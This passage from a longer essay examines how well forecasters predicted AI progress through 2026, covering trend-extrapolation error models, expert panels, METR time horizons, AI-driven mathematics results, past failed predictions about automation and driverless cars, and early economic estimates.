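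Other questions were about quantities that change slowly, such as a country's energy mix. Next year's figure will be close to this year's, and closer still to this year's plus the usual change. A person who adjusts that number on their own judgment will often make it worse. These individual errors partly cancel out when many people answer, and the participants' median forecast was about one standard deviation more accurate than the typical individual's. There was weak evidence that the median beat a forecast of no change, but it did not beat extending the trend.

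None of this is a reason to expect AI to stop improving. In an AI Digest survey around the start of 2025, 421 people forecast AI's scores on five benchmarks for the end of that year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress?* reports how accurate they were. The last two columns below compare their errors with those of a no-change forecast.

| Benchmark | Start | Median forecast | Result | Median's error | No-change error |
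|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (AI research) | 0.61 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 0.03 | 0.52 |
| SWE-bench Verified (fixing software) | 71.7% | 88% | 80.9% | 7.1 | 9.2 |
| Cybench (hacking contests) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 20 | 47 |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 12.6 | 48.1 |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 24% | 40% | 40.7% | 0.7 | 16.7 |

On all five benchmarks, the forecasters were more accurate than a prediction of no change, though only narrowly on SWE-bench Verified, where they overestimated progress. Their forecasts for Cybench were far too low. Epoch AI suggests that some of them had not extrapolated the existing trend, and that others thought companies would avoid publishing high scores on a hacking test.

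The success of the trend forecast in the 2022 tournament is more relevant to AI. But forecasters have to choose the trend's scale and starting date, and different choices produced one-year forecasts of METR's time horizon ranging from about 8 hours to 86 hours.

### How quickly a trend forecast gets worse

Farmer and Lafond (2015), in *How predictable is technological progress?*, worked out how large the errors of a trend forecast should be and tested the answer on past technologies. They treated the logarithm of a technology's cost, $y$, as a random walk with drift:

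$$y_t = y_{t-1} + \mu + n_t$$

The drift $\mu$ is the average change per year, and $n_t$ is a random shock of typical size $K$. Shocks are permanent in this model. If the cost falls unusually far one year, later costs start from the lower level, whereas forecasts from a line fitted through all the data would return to the old path.

To forecast $\tau$ years ahead, a forecaster takes the average change over the last $m$ years and multiplies it by $\tau$. The forecast can then go wrong in two ways: new shocks accumulate, and the estimated drift may have been wrong from the start. If $\hat K$ is the shock size estimated from the same $m$ years, the typical (root-mean-square) error $s$, in multiples of $\hat K$, is

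$$s = \sqrt{\frac{(m-1)\,(\tau + \tau^2/m)}{m-3}}$$

The term $\tau$ comes from the shocks and $\tau^2/m$ from the misjudged drift, while the factors $m-1$ and $m-3$ allow for the uncertainty in $\hat K$. Here are some values of $s$:

| Years ahead | 1 | 5 | 10 | 20 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Trend based on 5 yearly changes | 1.5 | 4.5 | 7.7 | 14.1 |
| Trend based on 16 yearly changes | 1.1 | 2.8 | 4.3 | 7.2 |

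The drift term becomes the larger one when $\tau$ exceeds $m$, that is, when someone forecasts further ahead than the record goes back.

Farmer and Lafond tested the model on 53 technologies, from transistors and solar panels to polyester and Japanese beer. Starting from each past year in turn, they estimated the drift from the previous five yearly changes and forecast up to 20 years ahead, making 6,391 forecasts in all. Errors grew with the forecast horizon as the formula predicts, but the squared errors were about twice as large as predicted because good years tended to follow good years. Once they allowed for that, the model matched the errors well. There was some evidence that progress was slightly slower than the trend at horizons beyond 11 years, where the data are thinner.

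The solar panel data cover 33 years of price changes, with an average fall of about 10% a year and a typical shock of 0.15. From 2013 to 2030, the logarithm of the price is expected to fall by 1.7, and the full formula gives a standard error of about 1.03. For the price to be higher in 2030 than in 2013, it would have to exceed the forecast by about 1.65 standard errors, which has a probability of 5%.

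This test makes trends look somewhat more reliable than they are, because Farmer and Lafond started with 66 technologies and dropped 13 whose costs had not clearly fallen over the whole record. One of those dropped was nuclear electricity, whose cost rose. A forecaster in 1965 would not have known which technologies to drop. Experts didn't know either, and for several decades they underestimated future American nuclear costs by a factor of about three.

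More elaborate models may not help much. *How well do experience curves predict technological progress?* (2017) tested forecasts based on how much of a product companies had made, on the theory that practice lowers costs. These forecasts were only slightly more accurate than simple trend forecasts, and the two kinds usually missed in the same direction by similar amounts, so agreement between them is little reason for extra confidence.

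METR's time horizons go back to 2019, so by the rule about $\tau$ and $m$, the drift becomes the main source of error for forecasts beyond about 2033. For forecasts based only on the faster pace since 2024, this happens after about two years. AI is also improving faster than any technology in the sample, and the technologies that improved fastest had the largest shocks. DNA sequencing, the fastest, had a typical shock of 0.83. A one-year forecast for a technology that noisy, based on five yearly changes, would typically be wrong by a factor of 3.6.

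### The expert panel

In 2025 the Forecasting Research Institute began the Longitudinal Expert AI Panel, a monthly survey of experts, superforecasters and members of the public. In *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (2025), the experts predicted far less progress than the people who run AI companies did. Benjamin Todd, a writer on AI who joined the panel in August 2025, reviewed a year and a half of such forecasts in *Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it* (October 2026). According to Todd, superforecasters and the public underestimated progress the most, and experts underestimated it less. He judged company leaders slightly too optimistic, since what they expected in six months mostly happened in six to 18 months.

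Todd's own forecasts are a useful high-end comparison because they were higher than most of the panel's. For the end of 2026, Todd expected AI to score 32% on FrontierMath and 23% on LiveCodeBench Pro, a benchmark of hard programming problems. By the end of 2025, the best scores were already 40% and 53%. The best FrontierMath score reached 94% by September 2026, a level Todd had not expected until about 2030.

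Some of that last jump may come from repairs to the benchmark. According to Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)*, an update in June 2026 fixed errors in 42% of the problems. But the 40% score came before the repairs and was already above Todd's forecast for a year later. Months before Todd joined the panel, the AI Digest's respondents had forecast the result for the same benchmark and date almost perfectly, so the information needed for a good forecast was available.

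For time horizons, the panel's own figures give a clearer picture of what went wrong. Between 20 April and 11 May 2026, panellists forecast the longest 80% time horizon that any AI system would reach by the end of the year. The best so far was 1.5 hours. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* gives these medians:

| Group | 80% horizon by the end of 2026 | Year when it reaches 8 hours |
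|---|---|---|
| Experts | 3.4 hours | 2030 |
| Superforecasters | 3.5 hours | 2028 |
| Public | 3 hours | 2037 |

On 8 May, while the survey was still open, METR published an estimate of 3 hours 6 minutes for an early version of Claude Mythos Preview. Todd writes that AI had already reached the level most people expected for December. The estimate had reached only the public's median forecast, but the other two medians were less than half an hour higher.

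The experts' median forecast was that the horizon would grow from 1.5 hours to 3.4 by the end of December. That is about 1.2 doublings in a little over eight months, or one every seven months, which is consistent with exponential growth at roughly the average pace since 2019. METR estimates that the pace since 2023 has been one doubling every 131 days, which would have given 5.8 hours, and Todd forecast 6. By November the best 50% horizon was probably about 40 hours. If 80% horizons were still four to six times shorter, the best 80% horizon was already 7 to 10 hours. Models had probably reached the level that the median expert expected in 2030 within months of the survey.

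Todd gives two reasons for the early misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster trend since 2024 would last, so Todd's forecasts often fell halfway between the fast trend and the slow one. That was a reasonable hedge at the time, since a short run of fast progress often ends. Todd had also treated a rise from 2% to 4% on a benchmark as small, though it isn't small on a log-odds scale.

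### Mathematics

The largest forecasting errors were in mathematics. In December 2024, AI Impacts surveyed over 1,000 researchers who had published at leading AI conferences. According to Todd, their median date for AI to solve an open problem on par with a Millennium Prize problem was about 2054. The Millennium Prize problems are seven mathematical questions, each with a million-dollar prize, and mathematicians had solved one since the prizes began in 2000.

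Each respondent in these surveys gives three pairs of a year and a probability. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) explains that analysts get a date by fitting a smooth distribution to each person's answers and then combining the distributions, and that both steps require judgement. The researchers were badly wrong, but their median of 2054 still left some chance of an earlier date. If the chance were the same every year, a median 29 years away would imply a 4% chance of success by September 2026.

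In July 2025 AI systems solved five of the six problems at the International Mathematical Olympiad, a contest for secondary-school students. Quanta Magazine's *The AI Revolution in Math Has Arrived* (2026) reports that few mathematicians had expected this so soon, but Olympiad problems have known answers, so it was unclear what the result meant for research. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Wave 2* (2025) reports forecasts made in August and September 2025 by 277 experts, 58 superforecasters and 1,022 members of the public. On research mathematics, the experts gave AI a 10% chance of solving or substantially helping to solve a Millennium Prize problem by 2027, a 20% chance by 2030 and a 60% chance by 2040.

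Those figures are close to what the history of mathematics would suggest without any help from AI. AI Impacts' *Resolutions of mathematical conjectures over time* found that notable conjectures have had a half-life of about 100 years, meaning that half of them are still open a century after someone proposes them. With $n$ open problems and a half-life of $H$ years, the chance that someone solves at least one within $t$ years is

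$$P = 1 - 2^{-nt/H}$$

For the six open Millennium Prize problems, starting in September 2025, this gives 9% by the end of 2027, 20% by the end of 2030 and 47% by the end of 2040. The panel's experts may have reached their numbers differently, but for the first five years they were in effect forecasting that mathematics would continue at its old pace, with AI involved in whatever people solved.

At the start of August 2026, OpenAI announced that an internal model had solved ten problems, each for less than $2,000. Nobody had made progress on the main result of any of them for at least a decade. In September AI solved the Millennium Prize problem about the Navier–Stokes equations of fluid flow. On 6 October OpenAI released results on 372 open problems. One was a weaker form of the Riemann hypothesis, which the mathematician Tim Santens had considered "complete science fiction", according to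 Proofs and Prompts' *100+ reactions to 100+ solutions* (2026). On 20 November Levent Alpöge, an Anthropic employee working with internal Claude models, proved the Riemann hypothesis itself, an 1859 conjecture about the distribution of the prime numbers and another Millennium Prize problem.

Famous successes can give a misleading impression of the overall pace, so it helps to count solutions on a list chosen independently of which problems AI has solved. *Quantifying the mathocalypse* (djbinder, 2026) ranks open problems by how often papers mention them. Of the top 100, 32 were resolved in the six months to early December 2026, more than from 1992 to 2025. The previous record for a year was four. A half-life of 100 years implies that mathematicians will solve one of 100 such problems about every 17 months. That rate fits the years before 2026 well but doesn't fit those six months at all.

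OpenAI's release also gives the number of attempts, which lists of successes usually omit. *On mass-produced math* (Leech, Fraser and Grietzer, 2026) reports that OpenAI gave the model about 4,000 problems. Of the 372 results, 63% (about 234) were full solutions and another 27% solved special cases. The model therefore fully solved about 6% of the problems it was given. That is remarkable for problems on which mathematicians had been stuck, but it leaves much room for progress, since a later model can try the other 94%. Only 21% of the 372 results were counterexamples, so the model was not mainly searching for exceptions to other people's conjectures.

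Neither of the simple algorithms would have forecast any of this from the number of famous problems solved by AI, because that number had been zero for decades and both would have extended it at zero. A forecaster in 2024 would have had to track the difficulty of the problems AI could solve and judge how much harder the open problems were. FrontierMath provided a measure of this, and scores on it were rising quickly. Todd gave only a 7% chance of AI solving a problem of this rank by December 2027, partly because Todd expected a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and doing work that requires a new idea. Many people found that plausible, but AI got from one to the other in about a year.

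A few forecasters did better. Todd credits Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, with predicting the breakthroughs in July 2025, a forecast that Marcus called "pure fantasy". In *A beginning for mathematics*, the mathematician Daniel Litt wrote on 13 September 2026 that the trend would probably continue for another year, though this was hard to imagine. OpenAI published its 372 results three weeks later.

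### Which questions people ask

Most forecasters were right that AI would not yet have large effects on GDP or employment. They deserve some credit, but a forecast of no change was also right. They underestimated AI companies' revenue. The superforecasters on the panel expected OpenAI and Anthropic to have a combined annual revenue of $90 billion by the end of 2026, and the two companies passed $100 billion in July. Even the AI 2027 scenario, which describes an especially rapid path to advanced AI, projected less revenue for the largest AI company that September than Anthropic had. Revenue can exceed all these forecasts and still have little effect on GDP, because $100 billion is about a third of one percent of the American economy.

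The AI Digest's respondents were also much better at forecasting benchmarks than effects on the world. They expected $16 billion in annualised revenue for three leading AI companies at the end of 2025, but the figure was $30.4 billion. They expected 2% of Americans to name computers or technology as the country's most important problem, but about 0.6% did. The survey's organisers had given respondents an outdated figure for OpenAI's revenue, from the previous August, which explains part of the revenue miss. Epoch AI calculates that even with a better starting figure, the two- to threefold annual growth that many respondents expected would have produced a forecast of at most $19 billion.

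These scores depend heavily on the choice of questions. Survey organisers like benchmarks because they produce a clear number and have past results. But researchers build benchmarks from tasks that current systems fail and that look within reach, and companies then work to improve their scores. A survey full of benchmark questions therefore concentrates on areas where AI is likely to improve quickly, and forecasters who underestimate progress will score worse on it than they would on a broader set of questions.

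A list of bold public claims has the opposite bias. AI Forecast Ledger's *Every AI forecast, graded against reality* (2026) grades the most prominent predictions about AI. By September 2026, five of them could be settled, and only the one about Olympiad gold had come true. The other four were too optimistic, including one that AI agents would join the workforce in 2025. Five is a small sample, and people seldom make headlines by predicting that AI will improve at a moderate pace. The Ledger's score is therefore compatible with Todd's review, because the most prominent optimists expected progress too early while most other people expected it too late.

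Among the AI Digest's respondents, those who expected machines to outperform people at every task by 2030 did about as well on the 2025 questions as those who expected this later. The choice of respondents therefore matters less than it might seem, even though half of them held the earlier view, which is far from typical.

Wording can also change what a forecast means. According to the comments on the Forecasting Research Institute's *Introducing LEAP*, the panel's organisers revised their first report after critics objected to how it presented one question. The question was about what panellists would later say, but the report treated the answers as probabilities of the events themselves. These can be very different, because someone who is sure that AI will end up midway between two scenarios may expect the panel to split evenly between them without giving either scenario a 50% chance.

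The next large batch of questions from the 2022 tournament resolves in 2030. Fewer of these questions are about tests and more are about the economy, such as the share of people in work and the share of American GDP that comes from software. One question is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. In 2022 the superforecasters gave that a 1% chance and the experts 9%.

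## Where extended trends promised too much

In 1965, Herbert Simon predicted in *The Shape of Automation for Men and Management* that within twenty years machines would be able to do any work a person can do. His ten-year forecast for computer chess still had two years to run. Machines could not do all human work by 1985 and still cannot.

Simon extrapolated from real progress. A program he wrote with Newell and Shaw had proved 38 of the first 52 theorems in a chapter of Whitehead and Russell's *Principia Mathematica*. By the mid-1960s other programs could solve calculus problems, and algebra problems stated in simple English. People find such problems difficult, so it was natural to expect the easier parts of human work to follow. But forecasters who ranked tasks by how hard people find them left out the perception and everyday knowledge that people use without noticing. A calculus problem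 is already written in symbols and includes everything needed to solve it, while clearing a table requires recognising a glass in bad light and knowing that it might tip over.

In the most quoted forecast of the period, *Life* magazine reported in November 1970 that Marvin Minsky, a co-founder of MIT's AI laboratory, expected a machine with the general intelligence of an average human within three to eight years. Minsky later disputed the accuracy and context of the quotation, as Keenable's *AI predictions that missed their deadlines* notes. Minsky's 1967 book *Computation* is better evidence. It predicts that the problem of creating artificial intelligence will be substantially solved "within a generation", a longer timeline than the one in *Life* but still much too short.

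Keenable lists 23 people whose deadlines for AI passed unmet, and 22 of them expected success too soon. The list can't show how often optimists are wrong, because it includes only claims whose deadline has passed. A prediction that machines will do something by 1985 can be wrong only by being too early. The AI researchers whose median date for solving a Millennium Prize problem was 2054 were decades too late, but they wouldn't qualify for the list until that year.

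The roboticist Rodney Brooks thought in 2017 that people were overestimating AI in the short term for a third time, after the 1960s and the 1980s, and would probably underestimate it in the long term. Brooks (2017) credits the general rule to the futurist Roy Amara. Brooks also blamed the habit of watching a machine do one task and guessing what else it can do, which works well with people but is often wrong for machines. Brooks misjudged how far off some abilities were, too. As evidence that AI was far from improving itself, the essay pointed out that no program understood a page of code as well as a student one month into a first programming course. Language models could explain and correct such code about six years later.

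### Radiologists

Geoffrey Hinton, a pioneer of neural networks, had much better data than Simon. In the ImageNet competition, where programs sort photographs into a thousand categories, the best error rate fell from about 26% in 2011 to under 4% in 2015. In 2016 Hinton told a conference in Toronto that people should stop training radiologists, because deep learning would outperform them within five years, or perhaps ten.

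Hinton based his forecast about radiologists on extrapolating how accurately programs classified images. That accuracy did keep improving, but the forecast left out the rest of the job, such as deciding which scan a patient needs, performing procedures and discussing the findings with other doctors. By 2025, according to Keenable, hospitals were using AI as an aid and were still short of radiologists.

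It also left out the difference between a test set and a clinic. A program might correctly classify 95% of scans with a tumour and 95% of scans without one. If half the scans in the test set show tumours, 95% of the program's alarms are right. In a screening programme where 5 people in 1,000 have a tumour, the same program finds nearly all five but also raises about 50 false alarms, so somebody has to check the alarms when only about 9% of them are right.

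Hinton told the *New York Times* in 2025 that his remark about no longer training radiologists had been too broad, and that he was wrong about the timing but right about the direction. Some evidence supports him on the direction. In a Swedish trial with 80,000 women, AI support cut the work of reading mammograms by 44% without missing more cancers. His advice was still bad, because it depended on the whole job disappearing by a particular date.

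### A left turn across traffic

In *The New Division of Labor* (2004), the economists Frank Levy and Richard Murnane used a left turn across oncoming traffic as an example of what computers could hardly do. They found it hard to imagine anyone discovering the rules for making the turn, because a driver takes in so much at once. The evidence at the time supported their view. In March 2004, the American defence research agency DARPA held a race for driverless vehicles in the Mojave Desert, and the best entrant covered about seven miles of a course more than 140 miles long.

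Five vehicles finished a similar course the next year. In 2010 Google revealed that its test cars had driven 140,000 miles on public roads, with a person ready to take over. Engineers had combined some rules with laser scanners, detailed maps and software that learned from examples. They hadn't needed to write down everything a driver knows, just as nobody had needed to write Bar-Hillel's encyclopedia.

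Company leaders then made the opposite mistake and expected too much. In December 2015, Tesla's Elon Musk expected complete autonomy in about two years. In 2019, he promised a million robotaxis by 2020. Tesla began selling robotaxi rides in June 2025, in part of Austin and with an employee in the passenger seat.

Driverless taxis did arrive. In early 2026 Waymo, the company that grew out of Google's project, was giving more than 400,000 paid driverless rides a week in six American metropolitan areas. Its cars routinely turn left across traffic. By Waymo's count, they have had about 90% fewer crashes with serious injuries than human drivers in the same places. But they work only within mapped areas, and remote staff provide guidance when the software can't resolve a situation confidently. During a power cut in San Francisco in December 2025, so many cars requested help at dark traffic lights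 that some stopped and blocked the road.

Both sides had misjudged the gap between a demonstration and reliable operation in rare conditions. Levy and Murnane thought the difficulty lay in an ordinary manoeuvre, which test cars could handle within a few years. Musk saw cars handle ordinary driving and assumed little work remained. In October 2023 a human driver in San Francisco hit a pedestrian and threw her into the path of a driverless car from Cruise, a General Motors subsidiary. The Cruise car hit her, stopped, and then dragged her while trying to pull over. No ordinary test drive would have included that situation. General Motors stopped funding the service 14 months later.

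The arithmetic of the Tower of Hanoi also shows why this gap is so wide. If one mistake ruins the job, a system that gets each step right with probability $p$ completes $n$ steps with probability $p^n$:

| Reliability per step | Completes 100 steps | Completes 1,000 steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 37% | 0.004% |
| 99.9% | 90% | 37% |
| 99.99% | 99% | 90% |

If a car handles each junction correctly 99% of the time, a company that films three attempts at a 100-junction route has a 75% chance of recording at least one perfect drive. If the company offered 1,000 such drives a day to the public, about 630 would include a mistake. To reduce that to ten, the car would have to make mistakes a hundred times less often.

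The formula assumes that errors are independent and irreversible. A system that is 99% reliable at each step but notices and repairs nine out of ten of its mistakes does as well as one that is 99.9% reliable, and completes 100 steps about 90% of the time. Software agents can often do this because they can run the program, see the error and try again. A car can't undo a collision, so compounding errors are a much bigger problem for driving than for coding.

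Rare failures also take a long time to measure. Americans die in road accidents at a rate $r$ of roughly one per 100 million miles. For 95% confidence that a driverless car is no worse, it has to drive $n$ miles without a death, where

$$e^{-rn} = 0.05, \quad \text{so} \quad n = \frac{\ln 20}{r}$$

In *Driving to Safety* (2016), Nidhi Kalra and Susan Paddock of the RAND Corporation calculated that self-driving cars would have to drive 275 million miles without a death to show, with 95% confidence, that their fatality rate was no higher than the human rate of 1.09 deaths per 100 million miles. By September 2025, Waymo's cars had driven 127 million miles without a driver, less than half that distance.

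### Hours on a benchmark and hours at work

A similar dispute over AI agents began in November 2026. The AI 2027 team had called METR's time horizons the best available benchmark for extrapolating to very capable AI, according to Transformer's *Against the METR graph*, and people who share METR's chart often imply that AI may soon replace a large share of knowledge workers. On 21 November, Naam argued that internal data from two AI companies contradict such extrapolations.

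Naam compared two estimates of the 80% time horizon for the same models, one based on how well AI agents did on real research work at OpenAI and Google, and the other implied by METR's trend. METR's chart had stopped in May, so Naam converted the models' scores on the Epoch Capabilities Index into hours. The converted horizons were 33 times as long as the estimate from work at OpenAI and 41 times as long as the estimate from work at Google.

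A second comparison used the best models available on 1 September, for which the conversion gives a horizon of 26.7 hours. That was 133 times OpenAI's figure and 177 times Google's, so the horizons must have been about 12 minutes inside OpenAI and 9 minutes inside Google.

The OpenAI data come from *Research acceleration* (2026), the company's post about how its researchers use coding agents. Udinmwen's *AI agents ace 79% of training-run checks* (2026) reports that agents completed 46% of research tasks of two to four hours without human help. They succeeded at 79% of checks on training runs but failed 75% of complex coding tasks for inference, the software that runs finished models. The odds of success were therefore 11 times as high for the checks as for the coding tasks. METR's formula with a slope of 1 gives the same difference in odds when one task takes 11 times as long as another.

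These results and OpenAI's September post in the same series can both be true, although they seem to conflict on a casual reading. In the post, OpenAI announced that it had reached its goal of an automated "research intern", able to carry out well-defined tasks including some that take a skilled researcher a few days. An agent that sometimes finishes a three-day task can still fail more than one in five of the half-hour tasks that people give it.

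Naam lists three objections: the ECI may be the wrong measure, some of the tasks may be impossible, and Anthropic may be far ahead of the other companies.

The objection about the ECI gives good reason to doubt the larger ratios. An 80% horizon of 26.7 hours would normally go with a 50% horizon of more than 100 hours, but reports of GPT-6 Astra's abilities suggest a 50% horizon of about 40 hours. If the best 80% horizon was 7 to 10 hours, it was 35 to 50 times OpenAI's 12 minutes, rather than 133 times. The comparison between identical models is safer, but it also depends on converting index points into hours beyond the range METR could check.

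Impossible tasks matter more than one might expect. Real assignments sometimes lack essential information or rest on an idea that doesn't work, whereas METR removes broken tasks from its collection. If a share $q$ of tasks is impossible and METR's slope is 1, the chance of success on a task of length $t$ is

$$p = (1-q)\,\frac{h}{h+t}$$

where $h$ is the 50% horizon on the possible tasks. Here is the effect on a system for which $h$ is eight hours:

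| Impossible tasks | 80% horizon | 50% horizon |
|---|---|---|
| 0% | 2 hours | 8 hours |
| 10% | 1 hour | 6.4 hours |
| 15% | 30 minutes | 5.6 hours |
| 19% | 6 minutes | 5 hours |

At 20%, no task is short enough for an 80% success rate. The 50% horizon changes little by comparison, so it would have been a fairer basis for Naam's ratios. Fitting a curve of METR's type to OpenAI's figures, 80% at 12 minutes and 46% at about three hours, gives a rough 50% horizon of a little over two hours, which is 11 times the 80% horizon. On METR's tasks, the ratio is only four to six. At 50% success, the converted estimates would therefore be about 12 to 18 times too long instead of 33. This is only an approximation, because OpenAI's two figures may not describe exactly the same models.

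Some of the tasks the agents failed may be impossible for human researchers too. To show whether the agents or the tasks were at fault, OpenAI would have to publish how often its own staff succeed at the same work.

The 33-fold gap may also reflect whose hours are counted. METR times skilled people who are new to a project, and Kwa and colleagues found that such people took 5 to 18 times as long as the code's maintainers. If OpenAI's task lengths describe its own staff, who know their projects well, this difference alone could account for much of the gap. Errors in METR's measurements would account for less of it. ErnestScribbler found that a systematic error as large as the usual spread between people would move the horizons by a factor of 2.3 in either direction.

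The casual reading of METR's chart is still wrong. A manager who wants to know whether an agent can replace an experienced employee for an afternoon needs a figure that is based on that employee's hours and includes messy assignments. Naam is right that the benchmark figure is a poor answer to that question, and METR warns against using it that way. The ratio of 33 measures the gap between two quantities that people had been treating as one, and it doesn't show that METR measured its own quantity badly.

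### What Anthropic's data would settle

Naam's comparison leaves out Anthropic, which hasn't published comparable figures. METR examined the company from the inside and estimated that its capabilities were advancing about twice as fast as before. But according to METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), Anthropic, to avoid helping competitors, redacted most of the evidence that METR found most informative. So outsiders can't tell how far ahead Anthropic is.

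Tadepalli (2026) argues in *I don't expect superintelligence in 2027* that Anthropic is probably less far ahead than its staff believe. In informal polls, Anthropic employees reported that AI sped up their work by up to 12 times. Tadepalli calculates that even a sevenfold speedup would mean the company should prefer losing 98% of its researchers, or 91% of its computing for experiments, to losing its best models. When OpenAI asked its researchers about such trade-offs, the median researcher was willing to give up 40% of headcount or 30% of the team's computing to use the newest models instead of GPT-5.2, which implies a speedup of about 1.3 times. That figure excludes any speedup from GPT-5.2 itself, but the gap between 1.3 and 12 is too wide for that omission to explain fully.

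Tadepalli also thinks Anthropic has probably expanded the computing power it uses for experiments faster than usual, since more productive researchers can use more of it. In one model, doubling the trend in that computing power would by itself make progress about 1.24 times as fast. Google's results look more like OpenAI's than like METR's account of Anthropic, yet Google has caught up on public benchmarks. If AI assistance were already decisive, a company with less of it should have fallen behind.

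### Work without quick feedback

Benchmark trends overstate progress on real work, probably in part because of how developers train the models. Reinforcement learning works best when a computer can check each attempt, as in coding and mathematics. A coding agent can learn from thousands of failed programs in a day. Reinforcement learning is harder to use when nobody can define success exactly or when results take a long time, as Newsroom America explains. A new research direction, for example, may take months to fail.

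The models' poor results on METR's November tests of judgement fit this explanation. The computer scientist Sayash Kapoor wasn't surprised by the weakness on open-ended tasks and thought researchers needed to do much more work to understand it. The tests covered only a few kinds of judgement, and newer models did better on at least one of them, so the results are evidence of a lag rather than a fixed limit.

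Even in programming, an automatic check can pass work that a person would reject, because missing documentation and poor code quality don't make a test fail. In a 2025 METR study, Claude 3.7 Sonnet passed the tests on 38% of 18 real software tasks, but none of the results that reviewers examined was ready to use.

### AI 2027 from both sides

The AI 2027 scenario, published in April 2025, describes AI automating coding and then reaching superintelligence during 2027. Lifland and Kokotajlo (2026), who co-wrote the scenario, estimated in *Grading AI 2027's 2025 Predictions* that measurable quantities progressed at roughly 65% of the scenario's pace in 2025, and that most of the qualitative predictions were on schedule. In July 2026 they raised the 65% to about 75% as more data came in. Their original estimate would also have been 75% if they had averaged over individual predictions instead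 of categories, but they considered that a worse indicator.

Time horizons also grew more slowly than the scenario predicted. A commenter on tdo's *tdko's Shortform* (2025) read the scenario's curve as reaching an 80% horizon of four hours at the end of 2025. GPT-5 had managed 25 minutes that August, which the commenter took as strong evidence against the curve. In May 2026, METR published an estimate of just over three hours for the early version of Claude Mythos Preview. So 13 months after the scenario's publication, AI had come most of the way to a level the scenario had predicted in less than nine months, which is a little under two-thirds of the predicted pace.

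Lifland and Kokotajlo calculated that at 65% of the scenario's pace, its year of rapid takeoff would run from late 2027 to mid-2029. The same calculation with 75% gives about August 2027 to November 2028. Before counting any help from AI in research, they expected somewhat slower progress than this because growth in computing and staff would slow.

Naam's ratios for AI 2027 look far worse, at 111 for OpenAI and 114 for Google, but the two assessments are compatible. At 75% of the scenario's pace, AI would have been about four months behind it in September 2026. If horizons double every 3.6 months, four months is a factor of about two. Most of the remaining factor of about 50 has to come from the difference between benchmark tasks and a company's daily work. The scenario's supporting forecast allowed extra time for that difference, so the difference alone doesn't refute the forecast, but a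 gap this large suggests the allowance was too small.

By contrast, Mowshowitz considers METR's estimate of a twofold acceleration at Anthropic several months ahead of the AI 2027 scenario. The scenario's authors shortened their timelines after that report, one of several such changes that Mowshowitz (2026) collects in *Quickly, There's No Time*. According to Tadepalli, they now give a 35% to 65% chance that AI will match or exceed top experts at virtually all cognitive tasks by the end of 2027.

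Tadepalli's main objection is that METR's report concerns the automation of AI research, while AI 2027 also depends on AI becoming excellent at everything else. Many sceptics already accept that AI will speed up AI research, but doubt that doing more of it would be enough to give AI the data and experience it would need in other fields. METR's report doesn't address that doubt. So far, AI 2027 has predicted somewhat faster progress than has occurred on benchmarks, and much faster progress than has occurred on ordinary work. Its most important claim, about what happens after AI automates AI research, remains untested.

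### When a benchmark trend carries over

A large gap between a benchmark and real work doesn't by itself stop a trend from carrying over. If the horizon at work is always shorter than the benchmark horizon by the same factor $c$, and the benchmark horizon doubles every $T$ months, work lags behind by

$$\text{lag} = T \log_2 c$$

With a doubling time of 3.6 months, Naam's factor of 33 for OpenAI equals a lag of 18 months, and the factor of 41 for Google equals 19 months. A forecaster could then keep METR's trend and move its dates a year and a half later.

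Requiring higher reliability works the same way. METR doesn't report a 99% horizon because measuring it would take many more very short tasks, but it expects a similar trend. With a slope of 1, the 99% horizon is 1/99 of the 50% horizon, so it lags by about two years at the current pace. If success falls off as slowly with length as it seems to at OpenAI, the lag is more than three years.

The extrapolation therefore depends on whether $c$ stays constant, and Naam says it is growing. Inside OpenAI, the 80% horizon grew much more slowly between June and October 2026 than METR's trend would predict. If that continues, the benchmark trend doesn't carry over to this kind of work at all. But even on METR's trend, the horizon would only have slightly more than doubled in those four months, and a change that small is hard to detect in noisy records. Researchers had also been giving their agents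 increasingly complex tasks, according to OpenAI's September post. If a two-hour assignment in October was harder than one in June, a flat success rate could hide an improvement.

The factor is most likely to stay constant where the work resembles the test, meaning that the instructions contain what the agent needs, a computer can quickly check the result, and a failed attempt can be retried with little harm. Much programming is like this, and so is mathematics with computer-checked proofs. The factor is likely to be larger, and may grow, where the job depends on years of context, where nobody finds out for months whether a decision was right, or where one rare mistake can do great damage. METR expects horizons across all economically valuable tasks to differ by several orders of magnitude. A forecaster therefore needs at least a few measurements from the job itself, taken at the success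 rate the job requires and repeated on comparable tasks as the models improve.

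## From single tasks to the whole economy

The value of speeding up one task depends on the tasks around it and on whether people rearrange their work to take advantage. If an architect draws plans twice as fast, the town doesn't build twice as many houses, because its bricklayers, planning officers and banks still work at their old speed. For the same reason, a forecaster who knew exactly which tasks AI could do in 2030, how reliably and at what price, would still struggle to predict its effect on the whole economy.

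Economists often start by adding up tasks all the same, and for small changes this works well. By a result called Hulten's theorem, the gain for the whole economy is approximately

$$\Delta \ln \text{TFP} \approx \sum_i s_i\,c_i$$

Total factor productivity (TFP) measures how much an economy produces from a given amount of labour and capital. Here $s_i$ is task $i$'s share of GDP, and $c_i$ is the proportional fall in its cost. If a task accounts for 2% of GDP and becomes 10% cheaper, TFP rises by 0.2%.

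### Acemoglu's estimate

In *The Simple Macroeconomics of AI* (2024), the MIT economist Daron Acemoglu used the theorem to forecast the effect of AI over ten years. He replaced the long sum with four averages:

| Input | Value | Where it came from |
|---|---|---|
| Share of GDP in tasks exposed to AI | 19.9% | ratings of tasks by people and by GPT-4 |
| Share of those tasks that firms can profitably automate | 23% | a study of computer vision |
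| Average saving in labour costs | 27% | two studies of people working with AI |
| Labour's share of the value of those tasks | 57% | economic statistics |

Multiplying them gives

$$0.199 \times 0.23 \times 0.27 \times 0.57 \approx 0.007$$

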